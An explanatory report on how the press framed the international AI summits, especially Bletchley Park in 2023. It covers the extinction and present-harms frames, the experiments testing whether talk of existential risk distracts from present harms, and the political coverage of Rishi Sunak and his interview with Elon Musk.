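# Press coverage of the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

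## What were the AI summits, and what is a news frame?

The international AI summits are meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss the risks, rules and uses of artificial intelligence. The British government held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country estate where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The series has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the theme and most of the guests, and each summit so far has produced a declaration, a non-binding statement that the governments present may sign.

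Most people know the summits only from the news, and reporters at the same meeting can write very different stories. Comparing those stories requires the basic facts of each meeting and some terms from the study of news.

### The four summits

| Place and date | Host | Official name | Scale | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | About 100 participants; 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report |
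| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 (leaders by video link) | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of ten countries and the EU online; ministers in person | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with 58 countries signing |
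| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | About 600,000 attendees; delegations from more than 100 countries | Declaration with the support of 92 countries; voluntary promises by 13 companies |

The attendance figures measure different things. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives a limit of around 100 participants, set to keep the discussion small. The New Delhi figure comes from *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. That figure must include visitors to a public exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. Reporters at Bletchley had a small, mostly closed meeting to write about, while those in New Delhi had 22 heads of state or government and a trade fair.

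Only half of the Seoul summit was held in person. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* sets out a plan for Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea to chair an online leaders' session on the first day, and for digital ministers to meet in person on the second. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list but invited China only to the ministers' day. Ten national leaders and the EU agreed the declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A table by Singh and colleagues incorrectly gives nine countries.

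Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss federal communications office (BAKOM). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported from New Delhi.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The governments at Bletchley seem to have expected later meetings to keep the name "AI Safety Summit". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published in 2023, they resolved to keep working together through, among other things, "future international AI Safety Summits". No later host used that title. South Korea and Britain named the second meeting after Seoul and gave it three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity, which meant sharing AI's benefits fairly. The title of the leaders' session,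 which the British government announced in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, combined the first summit's name with the other two priorities: "Building upon the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". France then hosted the AI Action Summit, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit.

France had dropped "Safety" from the summit's title by May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump won a second term as American president. In the Seoul Declaration that month, leaders looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The new administration may have affected the mood in Paris, but it cannot be the reason for the change of title.

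The agenda widened along with the names. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) describe Bletchley as focused on the safety of advanced AI, Seoul as adding the technology's benefits, and Paris as extending to topics such as the future of work and culture. They wanted the series to keep advanced AI at its core. Their group included Google DeepMind staff and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, so they had some stake in that answer. Singh and colleagues trace the same path and mostly welcome it, because they think it shows that a country of the Global South (the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) can set the terms of the discussion. They count 15 references to safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris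 statement and none in New Delhi's. The move away from safety was less complete than the last count suggests, though, since one of New Delhi's seven working groups was titled "Safe and Trusted AI".

### What a frame is

A host that calls its meeting a "Safety Summit" gives journalists a ready-made account of its purpose, which is that governments have come to deal with a danger. Scholars of news call such an account a frame. In a widely used definition by the American political communication scholar Robert Entman, framing means selecting certain parts of a situation and making them prominent in a text, so that the text favours one interpretation. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four parts of a full frame: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Its example is American coverage of foreign civil wars during the cold war, which presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as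 the cause, their "atheistic aggression" as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

Many articles contain only two or three of the parts of a frame, and a single sentence can supply several. Entman looks for frames in keywords, stock phrases, stereotyped images and the choice of sources. Omissions matter too, because focusing on one side of an issue draws attention away from the others.

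An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much framing can affect people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose A. In a second experiment, they described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 per cent chose the certain option. The expected toll was 400 deaths for every option in both experiments, so the wording alone had reversed the majority's choice.

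Newspapers almost never offer such a clean comparison. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complain that many studies confuse frame with content. An article on the financial risks of a policy and an article on its social consequences present different information, not the same information in two ways. If differences in content also count as framing, the word covers nearly all persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar later argued that the concept had become so broad that it explained almost nothing.

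This is a good objection to claims about effects on readers, because two articles that frame a summit differently will usually contain different facts as well, and nobody can tell from the articles how much of any effect came from the wording. Entman's looser sense of "frame" can still describe what a newspaper chose to print. It doesn't measure what readers came to believe, and Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

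### Bletchley under three frames

Bletchley is a good example because its official papers could support several different news stories. The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The British definition covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify by 2026. The UK government singled out two dangers. One was misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that are meant to follow human intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and to each country's own policy. The declaration that governments agreed at the summit is broader than this agenda. It covers AI in housing, employment and justice, as well as the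 possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The three versions that follow are inventions, but each draws on real features of the meeting.

Under an extinction frame, the problem is existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. The cause is a few companies racing to build systems they do not fully understand. Governments that ignore the risk are reckless, while those at Bletchley, including rivals such as the United States and China, have begun to take responsibility. The remedy is international cooperation on research and on testing the most powerful models. An article with this frame would lead with the word "catastrophic" and give little space to biased hiring software. It would probably also mention the wartime codebreakers, because, according to Entman, a text can make information stand out by linking it to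 a familiar symbol.

The extinction frame also goes beyond the official texts, since neither the introduction nor the declaration contains the word "extinction" or "existential". "Catastrophic" is a weaker term, because a catastrophe can kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe Bletchley in retrospect as a conversation about existential risks. A reporter who used either word in 2023 got it from a speech, an interview or the wider debate about AI, not from the text that governments agreed.

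An article with a present-harms frame treats the summit's agenda as the problem. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. The article attributes them to the companies that sell the systems and the governments that have failed to regulate them. It criticizes the hosts for inviting AI companies to a meeting of 100 people while leaving bias and discrimination to be discussed elsewhere. It calls for binding laws now and a larger say for the people affected. It leads with a passage from the British introduction that the first article would leave out.

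AI hardly matters in a party-politics frame. The problem is that Sunak wants to look like a statesman before a general election due by January 2025, and the cause is the state of his party. The judgement could be that he is showing vanity or leadership, depending on the newspaper. His live interview with the entrepreneur Elon Musk on the summit's second day is a central detail here, but would be a minor one in the other two versions. Often there is no remedy, except perhaps the election.

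All three articles could pass a fact-check, and adding a quotation from the other side would not be enough to change any of their frames. Entman distinguishes between scattering a few opposing facts through an article and challenging its dominant frame. Quoting a researcher on bias for two sentences at the end of a story about extinction only adds opposing facts. Identifying the frame requires looking at what the headline, the opening and the main sources have in common.

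### How much coverage, and what kind

Frames concern the kind of story a summit gets, while salience concerns how much coverage it gets. Entman uses "salience" for making information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences", which can happen inside a single paragraph. Across a whole newspaper, it means prominence, which depends on how many stories there are, how long they run and where the editors put them. Frame and salience can change independently. A summit may keep its old frame but move to the inside pages, or it may stay on the front page under a frame that its host dislikes.

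Agenda-setting theory connects salience to public opinion. Its motto comes from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign, in a study summarised in *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues the government should do something about. They also analysed the political news those voters received from four local papers, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and two television networks. The voters' ranking of the issues almost perfectly matched the amount of coverage each issue received.

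McCombs and Shaw took this to mean that the news had shaped the voters' priorities, but a match between two lists cannot show that by itself. Weiss reports that later scholars argued that editors also follow what audiences want, and that politicians and public relations staff help decide what editors cover. The second point applies to summits, since a government that gathers foreign leaders and technology executives is partly trying to get a subject into the news.

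According to Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting theory is about whether people think about an issue, while framing theory is about how they think about it. A news story can tie tax policy to unemployment, for example, so that readers judge taxes by their effect on jobs. A story can also tie an AI summit to a prime minister's career, and a reader may then judge the summit by whether it helped that career. Researchers dispute the border between the two theories. McCombs came to treat framing as a more refined form of agenda-setting, in which the news makes some aspects of an issue more salient than others. Many researchers reject this view because they think the two involve different mental processes. The dispute is about how readers think, so it matters less for studying the coverage itself, where anyone can count the stories about a summit and separately describe their angle.

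The evidence on both is more modest for the AI summits than in the Chapel Hill study. Most of it comes from close reading of named articles, which can establish what a newspaper printed and how it arranged the material, but not whether the rest of the press did the same. Delegates, campaigners and policy analysts have also described the meetings and the reporting, though many of them wanted the summits to go in a particular direction. A few studies count themes across large numbers of articles, but these cover AI news in general. They can show a trend that summit reporting may have followed, but they don't measure that reporting itself.

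## Was Bletchley reported as a summit about extinction or about present harms?

Reporters covered both extinction and present harms, often in the same article. The possibility that AI could end humanity tended to appear in the headline or in a background sentence near the top, while critics' complaints about biased software, lost jobs and the summit's narrow guest list tended to come later. This pattern is drawn from individual articles from late October and early November 2023, not from a count of all coverage.

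### Where the extinction frame came from

Some of the talk of catastrophe came from the British government. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported for Bloomberg that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A journalist who wrote about catastrophe was therefore partly reporting the host's position. Sunak was more cautious about existential risk. Computer Weekly, a British technology magazine, quoted him as saying that it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", although the consequences would be very serious if it happened.

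Just before the summit opened, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese academics who were going to Bletchley had signed a statement with Western colleagues. The newspaper summarized the statement as saying that AI "will pose" an "existential risk to humanity" within decades, but the text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* says "may pose". The newspaper also reported that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, put less weight on existential risk and covered discrimination by algorithms and effects on jobs.

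Editors could also choose which danger to report from a document that described several. On 24 October, about two dozen researchers, including the well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a short paper on advanced AI. The headline of The Next Web's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023) came from the paper's warnings about the future and did not mention the researchers' concern about ongoing harms. *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*, on the left-leaning American news site Common Dreams, quoted their call to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks".

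The Guardian's weekly edition built its summit feature around the dispute over extinction. *Hope or horror?* (Milmo, 2023) opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed a statement in May comparing the threat of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. It gives the "uneasy gap between hope and horror" as a key reason for the summit. The Day, a news service for schools, framed the summit around extinction most plainly, with the headline *First AI summit mulls end of humanity risk*.

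News agencies spread the frame abroad. A Reuters story about China agreeing to work with the United States and the European Union ran in the South China Morning Post as *US, China and EU agree to work together on AI risks* (2023), and the Japan Times (2023) published nearly the same text. The story's second paragraph explained why governments were meeting: some executives and politicians had warned that rapid AI development "poses an existential threat to the world if not controlled", and governments were now racing to design safeguards. That sentence contains a problem, a cause and a remedy, three of the four parts of a frame in Entman's definition. The South China Morning Post also put the warning under the headline, although the news was about diplomacy.

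The discussions at Bletchley were calmer than this background suggested. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four subjects: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue" AI, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, such as bias, unemployment and disinformation. It also quotes the summit's official record, according to which current systems are "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". DW's *AI: Doomers and tech bosses at odds at Bletchley Park summit* (2023) cites a different official summary, which used the word "existential" for a threat to democracy, human rights and equality. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, still described the debate as one about the end of the world.

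### The case for present harms

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations sent Sunak an open letter. Three British groups coordinated it: the TUC, the national federation of trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say in how organisations use data; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. Amnesty International and Mozilla were among the signatories.

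The letter's signatories called the summit a "closed door event", "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. Their own examples were of an algorithm firing someone from a job, a lender judging an applicant by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. The letter has all four parts of a frame, because the signatories named the problem (harm "in the here and now"), blamed a handful of large companies, condemned the exclusion of the people affected, and asked for those people to have an equal say. They did not dismiss future dangers, and wrote that dealing with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

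Another group of critics, a coalition led by the non-profit journalism organisation The Citizens, held the rival People's Summit for AI Safety on the same day. In The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it "an antidote to the government's Summit", and their director, Clara Maguire, accused ministers of looking years ahead while ignoring damage that was already happening. The actor and film-maker Winter promoted the event in the Big Issue, a British magazine that homeless people sell on the street. After the first day at Bletchley, Maguire complained that today's risks were still not on the prime minister's agenda. That was an exaggeration, since delegates discussed bias and disinformation. The headline on her statement, The Citizens' *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*, referred to Sunak's interview with Elon Musk.

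Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, was the most prominent person to take up the critics' case. She spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day and went to Bletchley on the second. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with cyberattacks and biological weapons that "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and called these threats profound. Then she described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy full of false information. She concluded that governments had to deal with the "full spectrum" of risk.

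Harris's question was an effective argument about what deserves a government's attention, because she applied the summit's word "existential" to people whom readers could picture. It was weak as a point about definitions, since a ruined life, however terrible, is a different kind of loss from the end of humanity.

Journalists and analysts still drew different points from the speech. CSIS quoted the healthcare question as a diplomatic version of the critics' complaint. *Kamala Harris proposes goals for AI governance*, published by New India Abroad, a news site for the Indian diaspora, stressed the existential threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons near the top. Perrigo (2023), in TIME magazine's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, treated the speech mainly as a set of American announcements that threatened to overshadow the hosts.

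Some on the political right and in the business press also opposed the focus on extinction. A columnist for ConservativeHome, a website for supporters of Sunak's party, called the summit's focus on existential risk "a waste of time" and wanted to leave the subject to philosophers. *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, a column in the London business newspaper City AM, argued for attention to workplaces, where most people will deal with AI systems. The writer recalled a participant at a Conservative conference roundtable saying that only talk of "life and death" gets people to attend, but conceded that the technology department had begun to acknowledge social and economic harms, including disruption to work.

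### How the critics reached the news

The open letter's signatories complained that the summit had marginalised workers and communities, but the press did cover their letter. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a record kept by the letter's organisers, lists 49 entries for the week from 30 October to 6 November: 39 digital items, two news agencies and eight broadcasts. The outlets include the Daily Mail, the Guardian, Bloomberg, Sky News and the BBC's evening television news.

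The organisers used the methods of any well-run press campaign. They gave the story to the Financial Times as an exclusive, so the newspaper that reported the scientists' warning of existential risk also broke the news of the letter against such warnings. They sent everyone else a press release, Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), with quotations from three spokespeople. Further Education News and the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, used its headline almost word for word. Spokespeople from Connected by Data did the broadcast interviews. It probably helped that the main sessions at Bletchley were closed, since reporters needed somebody to talk to. According to the organisers, the letter's website had only 4,600 visitors, so most people who heard about the letter must have done so through the news.

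However, the number 49 overstates the reach. The Financial Times appears twice, once for a letter to the editor, and the Guardian appears three times, always with a link to its opinion pages. One Guardian piece dates from 16 November, well after the week in question. ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and Industrial Equipment News all carried the same Associated Press story, and the agency also has its own entry. Two other items come from publications for employment lawyers and personnel managers. Six of the links have Musk's name in their addresses.

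The letter's organisers listed an Associated Press story, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), as a "media appearance" for their campaign. The story opens with fears that frontier AI could "endanger humanity", and the picture caption mentions "existential threats". It presumably mentioned the campaign, but its headline and opening use the extinction frame. This is close to what Entman meant by scattering opposing facts through a story without challenging its main interpretation. The list is good evidence that journalists heard the critics, but much weaker evidence that the critics changed the kind of story journalists wrote.

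Some critics of the industry's influence did get fuller coverage. Perrigo's report for TIME covers protesters who wanted a pause in AI training and company executives who did not, but it also gives several paragraphs to people who thought the industry had too much influence. One of them, Amba Kak, who directs the American research group AI Now Institute, told him that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". The AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) records her warning to government leaders and AI executives at Bletchley about the concentration of economic power in a few companies. CSIS reported that most of the campaign groups in town had met at the British Library instead because they were not on the guest list.

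Kak's word "capture" had already appeared in the Guardian, used by someone in the opposite camp. In *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, Stacey and Milmo (2023) interviewed Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and had been invited to Bletchley. Leahy also accused technology companies of trying to capture the summit, but he feared that they would win permission to build "god-like" AI almost unchecked. The two camps differed over what the companies would do with their influence, but both blamed the companies, and a reporter who sorted sources into "doomers" and their opponents could easily miss this agreement.

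### "Criti-hype"

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, judged the coverage more harshly. It argued that reporting on Bletchley largely repeated the organisers' emphasis on frontier risks, and that even critical articles reinforced the idea that the technology was unstoppable. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for this second fault, in which critics accept the inflated claims of the industry they attack.

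Some of the articles fit the charge well. The ConservativeHome columnist dismissed extinction as science fiction, then supported the case for "existing harms" with a spectacular forecast, Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. The columnist also accepted that AI might help people make biological weapons, one of the dangers the British government had called the summit to discuss. City AM used the phrase "god-like AI" in its headline to tell readers to think about something else.

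The open letter did not exaggerate what AI could do, though editors may have done so when they covered it. The signatories were complaining about the careless use of ordinary software. Software doesn't need to be very intelligent to refuse someone a loan because of a postcode, and the signatories described predictive policing as a tool that doesn't work.

The idea of criti-hype also has a weakness. An article that warns about a powerful technology counts as hype, and so may one that mocks the warning, because it still repeats the claim. Yet how powerful the technology is, or soon will be, is a question of fact. If a danger is real, a reporter who plays it down to avoid adding to the hype also misinforms readers. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about emphasis is stronger, because anyone can check it against headlines and opening paragraphs, and the agency stories by Reuters and the Associated Press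 support it.

### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Most of the critics believed that focusing on extinction draws attention away from present harms. The best-known short statement of this view is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and decide who counts as an expert.

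The argument is strongest where resources are scarce. Seats and time at Bletchley were limited, so inviting a company executive left one fewer seat for a trade unionist, and time spent on rogue AI could not be spent on bias. Front pages and research budgets are also limited.

In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, eight million deaths. On this view, extinction belongs on the agenda even if it is speculative, because a small probability is enough. Journalists also had a reason to lead with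 extinction, because a meeting of rival powers about losing control of AI was new, while governments had discussed biased algorithms for years in other forums.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument in logical form and finds most of the difficulty in its causal claims. Critics say, for instance, that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both, and that the rush to build similar systems then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money drew effort away from present harms. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could have that effect.

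Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, a second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact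 would be if they happened.

If the distraction argument holds for individual readers, those who saw the existential headlines should have rated immediate risks lower than others did. The table gives the effects in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value shows how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

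| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
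| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, but did not reliably reduce their concern about other risks. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, although only one of those is statistically significant. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

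The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the one result that doesn't fit. It is small on a ten-point scale, narrowly misses significance after the correction, and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be more accurate than the title's "do not distract".

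The experiments also provide little evidence about editors or ministers. Participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly, but an editor with one front page or a minister with 100 invitations has to choose. Extinction could therefore have crowded present harms out of the newspapers or the conference rooms without making any reader less worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

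The little evidence on these institutional questions comes from Bletchley itself and is mixed. The guest list supports the critics, but the agenda supports them less, because Kak told TIME that early plans had been almost entirely about distant harms and that the scope seemed to have widened late in the process, which she welcomed. Campaigners may have caused this change, though the timing alone can't prove it. The City AM columnist thought that talk of "species extinction" had provoked a "great swell of action" on AI at work, with conferences and union motions across the country. If so, the talk of extinction gave campaigners on present harms a chance to be heard.

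### Warnings without a movement

Some people who take extinction seriously have come to doubt the value of framing AI risk that way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a public movement for regulation. About 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranked low when pollsters asked which problems mattered most. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Bletchley summit and other widely reported events. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

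Their explanation is that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. To find out what might work better, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

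A forced choice ranks messages by preference, but it can't show that the last one has no effect, and the order may depend on the wording. For example, one badly received sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The abstract also overstates the result by placing existential risk last "across all demographics", because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for messages that would do so rather than describing what the news had done.

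Still, the ranking matches Hoes and Gilardi's finding on which dangers people consider more likely. It also suggests that the front pages of November 2023 could have only a limited effect. Trippenbach and colleagues found plenty of coverage and concern, but little sign by late 2025 that either had made AI a political priority for most people.

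## Why did British papers treat Bletchley as a story about Rishi Sunak?

Rishi Sunak made the summit a personal project while his party was 18 points behind in the polls, so political journalists covered it as part of his career. *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (Self, 2023), published on the news site Politics.co.uk, explained why a prime minister in that position might care so much about AI. It argued that leaders want to be remembered for something, and gave the example of Theresa May, who committed Britain to net zero carbon emissions by 2050 after the chaos of Brexit. Sunak could likewise be remembered for helping to protect the world from a new technology, even if he could not save the Conservative Party.

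Downing Street encouraged this kind of interest. According to a morning briefing in the New Statesman, a left-leaning political weekly, officials wanted Westminster's journalists to have a graphic advertising Sunak's interview with Elon Musk. The graphic showed the logo of X, Musk's social media platform, on the door of Number 10. The briefing's author thought Sunak had read the polls and wanted a more memorable achievement than "leading the party to a disastrous defeat".

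Technology reporters shared the story with political ones. Sky News had its deputy political editor, Sam Coates, on air, and a political correspondent and the technology editor at the Guardian worked together on the paper's interview with Connor Leahy before the summit. Political correspondents tend to ask whether a summit has helped the leader who called it. Hardman wrote *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* for the Spectator, a conservative weekly, straight after the closing press conference. Hardman pointed out that Sunak had proposed a single safety institute and that the United States was now setting up its own. Kamala Harris had also given a separate speech in London, which Hardman took as a sign that Washington would not follow Britain's lead.

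The summit also gave the two main parties something to argue about. On its second morning, Labour said companies should have to report to a regulator before training models above a certain level of capability. Hayward (2023), in *Voters don’t share Rishi Sunak’s easy-going approach to AI*, thought this was closer to public opinion than Sunak's promise not to "rush to regulate". In a survey Hayward cited, 71 per cent of people wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first even if it took longer, and 12 per cent preferred rapid innovation with some risk. The question was about companies rather than parties, and Hayward accepted that the cost of living would matter much more at an election.

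Even the danger of extinction became a point against Sunak. Self noted that Sunak told broadcasters not to be alarmist about AI and, in the same statement, compared its risks to pandemics and nuclear war. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak "inaction man" and said that if he believed the risks were that serious, he had no excuse for waiting.

### The interview with Elon Musk

Sunak interviewed Musk on the evening of 2 November at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. X had exclusive rights to broadcast the event, and other channels had to take their footage from X. A New Statesman reporter described how the organisers had put the press in the back rows on one side and had not let them ask questions. Businesspeople in the audience asked the questions instead.

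Reporters could not question Sunak or Musk, which probably made the coverage worse for Sunak because they could only describe how the two men behaved. Sunak took off his jacket, opened with Bill Gates's praise for Musk, and laughed when Musk suggested that AI friends might be better than human ones. When Musk predicted a world in which "no job is needed", Sunak said that work gave people purpose, but he did not ask how such a world would function.

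A Sky News report, which Newsio republished as *Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023), listed reasons for Sunak to ask Musk harder questions. Musk controlled satellite internet services that could affect the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and his business interests could conflict with British policy. The report called the event "softball" and said Sunak looked like the one trying to impress. The New European, an anti-Brexit weekly, went further with the headline *Sunak’s gruesome interview with Elon Musk demeaned the office of PM*. A Guardian column compared Sunak's starry eyes to a SpaceX telescope.

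Coates supplied the best-known line. The London Economic, a British news site, reproduced his post, which reads "Rishi Sunak X Elon Musk", followed by "One of the maddest events I've ever covered". He was plainly talking about the interview, but the accompanying article, Peat's *Sam Coates wraps on one of the ‘maddest events’ ever*, begins by saying that he had applied the phrase to "Rishi Sunak's AI summit". It also places the interview at Bletchley Park, as does a sketch in The Spectator Australia, *Elon and Rishi’s unseemly love-in* (2023). This small mistake helped to merge two different events. Ministers, scientists and executives spent two days at Bletchley discussing the risks of AI. The prime minister then held a friendly interview with Musk in London, which lasted less than an hour.

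The interview also drew attention away from the summit's results. Earlier that day, several governments and leading AI companies had agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. The Guardian reported that Musk's remarks had overshadowed this agreement in the news. Sunak was partly to blame, since he had scheduled the interview, a more entertaining but less important event, for a few hours later.

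The interview also led to more political stories. Sunak had said in it that Britain needed more of Silicon Valley's willingness to give up a regular salary and risk failure, and The Independent reported accusations that he was "out of touch". Later that month, the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner told him in Parliament that the "world cringed" at his welcome for Musk. The Independent posted a video of the exchange on its site, headlined *Sunak defends his ‘fawning welcome’ of Elon Musk to England*.

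Television viewers may have got a more cheerful story about the summit than readers of the political columns. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a non-partisan think tank, Gill recalled prime-time news dominated by driverless cars and possible cures for cancer. This is one viewer's impression, since Gill gave no count of programmes.

### "The most extravagant job interview in history"

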